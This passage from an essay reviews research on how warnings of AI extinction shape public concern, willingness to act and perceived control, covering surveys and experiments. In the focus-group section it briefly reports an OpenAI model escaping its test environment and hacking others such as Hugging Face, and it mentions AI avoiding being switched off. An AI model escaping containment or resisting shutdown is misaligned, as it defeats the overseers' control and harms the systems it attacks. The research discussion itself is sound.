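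Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the essay only a few sentences, but their criticism of national securitisation applies to it. They argue that states competing for AI invest more, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centres before the rival gained an insurmountable advantage. This is a problem for step 3, because the more decisive the advantage, the stronger China's reason to prevent the United States from getting it. If the advantage is small, there is less reason to race.

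Aschenbrenner's defenders have two replies. The first is that China will compete whatever American essayists write, so restraint on one side would only give away the lead. That depends on what China is doing, which an analysis of American texts can't settle. The second comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves, who point out that a measure against a rival can protect everyone. If the American government makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it also keeps the models from criminals and terrorists. This supports the part of Aschenbrenner's conclusion about guarding laboratories but does little to support the part about staying ahead.

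Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to accelerate work on AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Securitisation theory predicts this kind of exceptional measure. But the commission's subject is competition with China, which gave it its own reasons for the recommendation, so this isn't evidence that the essay persuaded anyone.

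Events in 2025 suggest that the US government would have pursued the AI race without the warning. As Pérez-Urbina recounts, Trump's new administration replaced Biden's order with one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The government had dropped step 2 but continued to pursue the race. If talk of losing control increased support for a race, it probably did so among people who worried about safety and would otherwise have opposed one.

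### A danger to everybody

Other speakers have cited the same danger to argue for cooperation. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 and 2024, Chinese and Western scientists issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. They warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed an international system of governance. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called for international cooperation.

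Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call an appeal on this scale macrosecuritisation. They cite Sears, who found that past attempts had mostly failed because great powers put their own security ahead of humanity's. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two founders of securitisation theory, suggested that nations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does because a nation has a clear "other" to define itself against. The scholarly papers that portray AI as a self-aware rival give humanity such an opponent, but a less effective one than a foreign army because people can't see it and have never encountered it.

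Appeals to humanity can be used to justify measures as harsh as those justified by appeals to the nation. Bostrom has discussed governments using mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilisation. If everyone's survival depended on such surveillance, almost any intrusion might seem acceptable, which is why critics of securitisation worry about who gets to declare the emergency.

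Talk of national security does not always prevent cooperation. States first gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the threatened object matters less than the threat and the measures that follow. If two governments both fear that an AI system could escape its makers, each has an interest in the other's laboratories being careful, and might even help them. They have less reason to help if each fears that the other will use AI to dominate it, because greater care would only make the rival's laboratories better run.

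## Experiments on concern about present harms and willingness to act

If existential-risk warnings distract people from present harms, someone who has just read one should worry less about biased software or lost jobs than someone who hasn't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction on 10,800 people and found little support for it. But there is much less evidence about which warnings people would act on.

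### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected any answers.

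Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep differences in writing from affecting the answers, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times.

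Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome, which they call capability. They came to think this question might confuse how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

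| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
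| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay the same. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, which was 69. Testing that many at the 0.05 level would produce about three false positives on average even if no headline had any effect.

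The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven changes in concern about present harms were also increases, but only one remained significant after the adjustment, so the evidence that warnings increase this concern is weak too.

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis. Its adjusted P value narrowly misses the threshold, which is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason for doubt is that the same question produced a small rise in Study 3, which had more participants. Judging by the published figures for Study 3, including an unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true change there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. Unlike in Study 3, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.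 Either difference might explain the result, but with so many comparisons, chance is at least as plausible.

The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them, which makes sense. But they rated the impact of both as roughly equal, although catastrophes ought to be far worse. Perhaps some participants gave catastrophes lower impact ratings because they didn't believe they would happen, even though they were asked to suppose that they had.

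One exposure to five headlines did not consistently lower individual concern about present harms. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the most dramatic danger. It is weaker evidence against versions about time and money, because people can rate several problems as important without having to divide their time or money among them.

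A newspaper that prints a story about extinction usually leaves out another story, perhaps one about a biased hiring program. To learn what readers lose, we would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but their article gives no separate estimate of the difference between them.

Ratings from a single sitting also don't show how editors, donors and legislators divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves the institutional questions open. Hoes was more careful than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which leaves room for it to happen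 sometimes.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes in all, including whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development. In Study 2 they added AI's perceived power, feelings toward AI and support for regulating it. The article discusses results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made AI seem more powerful, as the selling account predicts, or made participants more willing to support new rules.

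### Messages that compete with one another

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. A message scores zero if respondents pick it as most and least compelling about equally often.

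Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well, whatever the wording. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it ranked fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it better. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy message could lower the result for a whole theme. Mental health, for example, did badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Wording alone is less likely to explain the low rank of existential risk, because it ranked low across so many groups.

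The method measures only relative appeal. Extinction messages could rank last and still lead some people to act who would otherwise have done nothing, and a control group that saw no message would have helped to test that. The respondents also only reported what they found compelling, and nobody checked whether they later wrote to a politician.

The researchers' interest in campaigning affects how far to trust their interpretation. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors come from there, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They write that they "need to mobilize" parts of the public, and they count themselves among the people moved to act by warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious wish to make the danger look silly. But they had already argued from psychology and earlier polls that talk of extinction fails, and they present the test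 as validation of that view. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, ends by claiming that a campaign on everyday concerns "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", which a two-day survey of which sentences people prefer cannot establish.

Their plan reverses the distraction hypothesis, in which talk of extinction draws attention away from jobs. These campaigners would use talk of jobs and children to create demand for measures against AI's risks, including the catastrophic ones. Someone who cares mainly about jobs might welcome the help, or suspect that the campaigners will lose interest in jobs once their law passes.

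Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low, despite the extinction statement and the pause letter, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides involving chatbots. A worried person might search for something else, so this is suggestive at most. The polls are no clearer. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 percent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post that makes a similar case, says it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's own survey. The figures may come from different questions, but until somebody reconciles them, neither is good evidence that the warnings have worked or backfired.

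### Newcomers and experts

An hour's conversation might change minds more easily than five headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised its argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought.

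About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who completed the survey both before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely without outside interference. Respondents chose among seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent, but this overstates the change. Sixty-one percent of people chose the same range both times, and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

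| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their views most, as the informing account predicts. Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to mean much. But Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard beforehand. An attendee who had just changed her mind might easily conclude that she hadn't known much, which alone could produce part of the pattern.

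A bigger problem is that the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in its title. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Also before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the extinction statement that mitigating the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the argument annoyed them.

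Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if upward shifts are more common than if shifts in both directions are equally common. Since 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them, this is strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't show why they changed their minds. The study had no control group, such as an audience for a talk by a sceptic or on another subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to raise their estimates. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring, though they used an anonymous poll and reported the study's limitations.

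Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable, because people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the questioner hopes for. Wilson, who favours short educational campaigns about catastrophic risk, found that 79 percent of participants in a pilot said they were more concerned after about three minutes with his material. At Harvard, where people gave an estimate before and after, only a third raised theirs after an hour.

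Experts who hadn't come to hear a particular speaker barely changed their views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on AI, Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, and a scenario from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, served as a baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

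Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed an effect the size of Hoes and Gilardi's. Answers to one statement also had little room to move, because 77 percent already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The readings drew objections, including one participant's complaint that the writers "extrapolate naively" from a graph.

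Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Sixty-three percent of his experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same aims, such as not being switched off. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear introduction should have moved these experts about as much as the talk moved Harvard's newcomers. Perhaps the few pages they read were too short, or perhaps people who build AI want evidence that an essay doesn't contain.

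### Who gives the warning

A company head who warns about his own product might persuade people because he knows it, or fail because they suspect him of advertising. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same warning and vary only whether it came from a company head, a university scientist or an employee who had resigned. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a similar experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. Zhang randomly attributed the post to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI, then measured how credible people found it and how much they feared AI. The published description covers the design but not the results. The experiment did not include former employees as a source, and it concerned AI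 risks in general rather than extinction.

The most recent test, a much less tidy one, came after the summer's incidents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of American liberals and conservatives who turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

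By the second round, in mid-August, more had come out about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The researchers replaced the three men with this story. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. The catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them.

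The comparison can't isolate the effect of the messenger, because Engagious replaced three names with a story, changing both who was speaking and what they said. Conservatives may have distrusted the men, or they may have wanted an example. The firm also revised the script to admit that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. It didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and its summary doesn't give the number of participants. The change between rounds was apparently large enough for the researchers to notice without statistics, but people who judge results that way are also more likely to see what they hoped to see.

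In the preprint *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, learning that there are platforms where AI agents talk to one another with little human oversight made AI seem more of an existential threat, especially to people who use AI heavily. This supports the idea that descriptions of existing systems can alarm people without a famous speaker. If the result holds up, the effect of a warning may depend less on the speaker's reputation than campaigners and their critics tend to assume.

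Company heads face a further difficulty because they address several audiences at once. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that their dire predictions help to raise money but frighten consumers. It cites an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, though the poll doesn't show how much of that is due to the company heads.

### From worry to action

Before a warning leads people to act, they have to believe it, consider the danger more pressing than their other problems, see it as a political issue, and find something to do that seems worth the effort. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings mainly concern the first step, and a warning that people believe can still fail at any of the later ones.

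In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and respondents put AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Someone can become more worried about extinction and still be more worried about rent, and a campaigner who measures only worry about extinction would count that as a success.

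Worry about AI doesn't always lead to political action. Jobs topped the message test, but Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) start from a similar puzzle in their experiment on the economic effects of AI. People widely expect AI to transform work, yet it hasn't become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

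Warnings of extinction may fail to move people to act because they leave people nothing to do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a motivating story needs somebody to rescue, and that extinction leaves nobody. This can't be the whole explanation, because campaigners did mobilise people against nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that those campaigners' audiences remembered Hiroshima and the ruined cities of Europe, so they already had some experience of such destruction. On that view, the obstacle is that AI has had no comparable disaster, which would also explain why a story about a real break-in persuaded people whom three famous men had not.

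People can also support measures against a danger without worrying about it, because they want those measures for other reasons. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives who mistrusted "more regulation" were more willing to accept specific rules. If support without worry is common, campaigners may not need to convince people of the danger to win their support, and rising support for regulation would be weak evidence that their warnings had persuaded anyone.

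Expressing support for a rule still takes less effort than writing a letter or voting, and some people who accepted the measures doubted that they would do much good. Liberals in the second round worried that companies would flout the measures or that officials would enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

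## Whether the warnings change perceived control

Perceived control is how far people believe that they, the developers or society can steer AI. Some liberals in the August focus groups accepted new rules for AI but doubted that officials could make companies obey them. A poll that measured only support for the rules would have missed this doubt, so researchers have to ask about perceived control directly. Perceived control can also differ from actual control, as when a driver feels in control because she doesn't know her brakes have failed.

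### Three beliefs about control

Perceived control covers three beliefs that a person can hold separately:

- I control the part that AI plays in my own life.
- Developers control the systems they build.
- Society can steer AI's course through laws, markets and public pressure.

Averaging people's ratings of perceived control can hide a warning's effects. Suppose a bookkeeper who drafts letters with a chatbot reads that engineers may be unable to shut down the next generation of AI systems, and that parliament could require a licence to build them. She can still stop using the chatbot, so she feels as much control over her own use as before. She loses confidence in engineers because she had assumed they could switch off anything they had built. But she becomes more hopeful about society because she hadn't known that parliament could step in. If she rated her own control, the engineers' control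 and society's control 5, 5 and 3 out of 7 before reading and 5, 3 and 5 afterwards, her average would not change.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, distinguishes the control individuals have over their own affairs from the control that prices, laws and institutions exert on everyone without anyone directing it. Public policy is a third, more indirect kind, through which people try to correct the results. Someone might therefore believe that society steers AI through lawsuits and customers' choices without believing that anyone is in charge.

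### Fatalism, reassurance and a shift of attention

Warnings may breed fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. Someone who reads that a machine might outwit its builders may conclude that she couldn't stop it either, and that neither could a parliament that understands it less well than they do. She may then see no reason to vote, campaign or even keep reading. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of online posts, describes someone who was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk. Such posts show that people sometimes react this way but not how often, because people who weren't troubled are unlikely to have posted about it.

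Fatalism about AI can also have other causes. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of United States Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses who often treated AI's development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that a pause wasn't feasible, although he knew that experts had called for one. Their warnings didn't overcome his belief in inevitability, which others had encouraged. But he wasn't fatalistic about regulation in general. In September 2023, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme for advanced AI.

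Warnings may instead reassure people. The pause letter's question about "loss of control" implies that there is control to lose, so a reader may infer that people have it today. She may then see the danger as lying in the future and assume that the software now ranking her job application is in safe hands. The conference paper *AI and the illusion of control* (2024) argues that generative AI's dazzling performance can make people feel in control, and that this illusion sets in when company heads deny any need to extend control to AI's effects on people's minds. The paper is about AI's performance rather than warnings, so it makes the reassurance hypothesis plausible but does not test it.

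Finally, warnings may change who seems to have control over AI without changing how much control people perceive overall. If the problem is a system that could escape its makers, the obvious remedies are containing it, licensing it and switching it off, and only laboratories and states can do these things. Teachers who refuse a marking program, or workers who bargain over the software that schedules their shifts, also have some control over AI, but it seems irrelevant to an escape. Oldenburg and Papyshev claim that people who warn of extinction push for centralised control, which fits this hypothesis. But they studied a manifesto, and its readers may not see control the way it does.

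The Internet Governance Project makes a slightly different complaint, that loose talk about autonomous machines distracts us from the people and organisations that deploy them. Under the shift hypothesis, some of those organisations become more prominent. Both could be true if readers come to see companies as the only ones who can prevent the danger rather than as its cause.

### What psychology predicts

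The communication scholar Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. In the model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they think the threat is small, they ignore the message. If they think it is large, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. They act against the danger if efficacy seems high, but if it seems low, they deal with their fear instead by avoiding the subject or denying the threat. They may even do the opposite of what the message recommends, according to *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019). For example, a smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may call a free clinic if its number is included, but may smoke to calm down if it isn't.

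*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) explains fear of AI with a model in which people feel fear when they perceive a large threat and little ability to cope with it. In its account, people fear what an AI system threatens to do rather than the system itself.

The evidence for the model comes mostly from health campaigns. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises a 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen, which pooled the results of many studies. It found that strong fear appeals with clear solutions changed attitudes and behaviour more than weak or unclear ones, while strong fear without a way to cope could backfire. A larger meta-analysis, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, also found that fear appeals worked better when they told people what to do, but found no conditions in which they backfired. So the benefit of offering a remedy is better established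 than the harm of leaving it out. It is also unclear how far either result applies to AI, because nobody can prevent human extinction alone, the way one person can stop smoking. A reader who wants to act has to believe that a law or treaty would work, and that her vote or letter would help bring it about.

Compensatory control theory, which the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues set out in 2008, holds that people find randomness disturbing. When they feel less control over their own lives, they look for order elsewhere, such as in a strong government or a controlling God. In some of the original experiments, people who had just recalled an event they couldn't control expressed more belief in a controlling God. A later replication in two countries didn't find this effect, so the theory is better treated as a source of hypotheses about AI than as established fact.

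The two theories make different predictions, which depend on the remedy in the warning:

| The warning offers | Witte's model predicts | Compensatory control theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible remedy | Efficacy seems low, so people avoid the subject or deny the danger | People feel less personal control and lean on whichever institution seems strong, even if the warning doesn't mention it |
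| A remedy that readers can help to carry out, such as a campaign for a law that could pass | People accept the warning and act | People keep their sense of control and have less need of a strong institution |
| A remedy that only laboratories or states can carry out | People support it if they think it would work, but do little themselves if they think they can't influence it | People still feel little personal control and lean on the laboratories or states |

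Fatalism is most likely when there is no remedy, and a shift of attention is most likely when only institutions can act. Neither theory directly predicts that warnings reassure people. But people who deny a danger because they can't bear to think about it might say in a survey that everything is under control, and their answers would look the same as those of people the warning had reassured.

Warnings could increase support for strict rules whether they raise or lower perceived control. Some people would support the rules because they thought society could steer AI, and others because they felt helpless and wanted somebody in charge, so we can't infer perceived control from support for regulation. We can't infer it from fear either, since in Witte's model a frightened person may or may not feel able to act.

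### What people say about control

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* found that in 2025 a majority of Americans felt they had little or no control over "whether AI is used in their lives". The news report *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* gives the figure as 57 percent and reports that 61 percent wanted more control. This is the best survey evidence on personal control, but it doesn't show that warnings reduced it. People have ordinary reasons to feel this way, such as search engines putting AI summaries above their results whether or not anyone asked for them.

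People who use AI heavily can feel more capable and still feel powerless about its place in society. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Koh, a father in Singapore whose son is autistic, said he no longer felt "out of control" after learning enough from a chatbot to judge the clinicians' expertise. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it. It's just going to happen."

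Most participants were very sceptical about AI's social effects, and some mentioned extinction, but they did not plan to change how they used it. The researchers chose people who already used chatbots every day, so the sample left out anyone AI had frightened away. Four of the nine researchers worked at Google, which sells a chatbot. The study also looked at people's sense of their own capability, which is broader than a feeling of control over AI. The interviews still show that someone can be confident about her own life and hopeless about society, so a single question about "control over AI" might misclassify Koh and Elsa.

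*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that asked more directly about developers and governments. One question was whether people trusted an AI's developers to keep all versions of it under control, including future versions, with "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average printed for this question duplicates another row of the table, which looks like a copying mistake. The average of the three questions about industry implies a figure of about 3.4, slightly below "not sure".

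Respondents were more positive about what governments could do. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI rules effectively averaged 4.79, but their trust in governments averaged only 3.09. They seem to have thought governments could control AI, but not to have trusted them to do it well. The survey ran from May to July 2023, when the extinction statement was in the news. There are no earlier answers to compare, so it is unclear whether warnings had changed these opinions.

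*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, 67 percent of 5,119 American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Confidence in institutions differs from perceived control. Someone who thinks Congress could regulate AI but won't would express no confidence and still believe that society can steer AI. The increase probably has little to do with warnings, because Democrats became more sceptical than Republicans as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Low confidence is also a problem for compensatory control theory, because people who feel helpless can rely only on an institution they think capable.

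Other surveys ask about control alongside different worries. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gave 1,800 Americans four statements about AI, including one that we risk "losing control over our lives" and another about existential threats to humanity. The researchers combined the answers into one score, which averaged 5.15 out of 7, so the score can't show whether people who feared existential threats also felt less control. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control, but gives no figures for that question. A voter might choose the economy because she thinks AI is under control, because losing control seems far-fetched to her, or because she expects to lose her job soon.

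### Correlations with fear and familiarity

In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany to study the link between fear of uncontrollable AI and views on regulation. They built a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of different variables depend on one another. About 70 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Among those who strongly agreed, 48 percent thought the European Union's AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

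Fear was barely related to support for having any legal requirements. Calculated from the network's probabilities, support was roughly 91 percent among the most fearful and 88 percent among the least. Overall support was 90 percent, so fear had little room to increase it.

Cremaschi and colleagues attribute 87.7 percent of the variance in opinions about the EU rules to this fear, but the underlying answers show a weaker link. Fewer than half of even the most fearful respondents thought the rules too weak. By a simple calculation from the published tables, fear accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in who gave that answer. Also, 77 percent of respondents had never heard of the EU rules, so many were probably expressing a general feeling about regulation.

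These are correlations, so the arrows in the diagram are not evidence of which belief came first. Someone who thinks the rules are weak has a good reason to fear that AI will escape control. The question was also about the future, so a person could fear that AI will become uncontrollable, think it is under control now, and want stricter rules because she believes rules work.

Experts' answers have the same limitation. In Field's survey, 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term. Learning about oversight may have made experts doubt this, or experts who already doubted it may have been more likely to study oversight. Either way, perceived control can be lower among people who know more, so a fall in perceived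 control after a warning isn't necessarily a sign of irrational panic.

### The experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read an extinction warning and then measured all three beliefs about control. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's perceived power, but a person can think AI is very powerful and still think people control it well.

The Harvard audience's answers don't measure perceived control either. Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the risk of extinction assuming that companies developing AI "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Because respondents had to suppose that society wouldn't steer AI, a higher estimate doesn't show that they had stopped believing it could. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. This is slight evidence against fatalism,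 because people who thought nothing would help would have little reason to want it to be a priority. But people may strongly support an effort they expect to fail.

In the closest experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in Britain read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Each person read a randomly chosen version of each description. In one version human officials did the work, and in another AI took over routine tasks and brought benefits. Three further versions kept the benefits but added a warning that the state would come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

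After each description, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7: that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and that anonymous forces beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives. The average rating was 4.14 when humans did the work, 4.50 when AI did it and the description gave its benefits without a warning, and between 5.36 and 5.43 when a warning was included. The warnings therefore added about 0.9 points. The share of participants above the middle of the scale rose from 45 percent with human officials to 82 percent with the warning about dependence.

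This is causal evidence that a short warning about AI can immediately make people feel less in control. Trust is a poor measure of perceived control, because reading only about AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but made people feel slightly less in control.

But the result may not apply to warnings about extinction. The warnings in the experiment described AI taking over decisions that officials make now, so people had good reason to conclude that they would have less control. A warning about a future superintelligence needn't change how people see their tax office. Wuttke and colleagues also combined a statement about the country with one about the participant's own life, so they can't tell which kind of control people felt they were losing. They asked nothing about developers, so they can't tell whether people thought a different group had gained control. No version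 of the warning offered a remedy, so the results can't show whether Witte's model or compensatory control theory is right.

A direct test would compare a neutral text with three versions of the same extinction warning: one without a remedy, one with a remedy readers could help carry out, and one with a remedy only laboratories or states could carry out. Researchers would ask separately about control over the reader's own life, the developers and society, and about who has that control as well as how much. They would repeat the questions some weeks later, because an initial sense of helplessness may not keep readers from acting later, for example by voting.

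## Attention to AI's present role in society

The Britons in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment felt less in control after reading about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions, not about extinction. Their concern was close to AI's present social role, meaning what AI systems already do in work, information, administration and private life, and who answers for it. To recognise that role, people have to notice where a system already makes decisions, gives advice, does work people used to do or keeps somebody company. They also have to find out who profits from it and who must put things right when it fails.

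Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars about the stories people tell about AI for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. One of them pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where few storytellers or members of the public spend their time. As a result, much of AI's present role can go unnoticed even if no one is hiding it.

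### One benefits office, described twice

Suppose a city council buys software that scores claims for housing benefit from 0 to 100 according to how closely they resemble past frauds. If a claim scores 80 or above, payments stop automatically until an official has checked it. A cleaner whose hours change every week scores 86, because irregular pay was common among the frauds in the records. The council has cut its checking staff from 12 people to two, and they take 11 weeks to reach her claim. They find nothing wrong and restore her payments, but she has already lost her flat.

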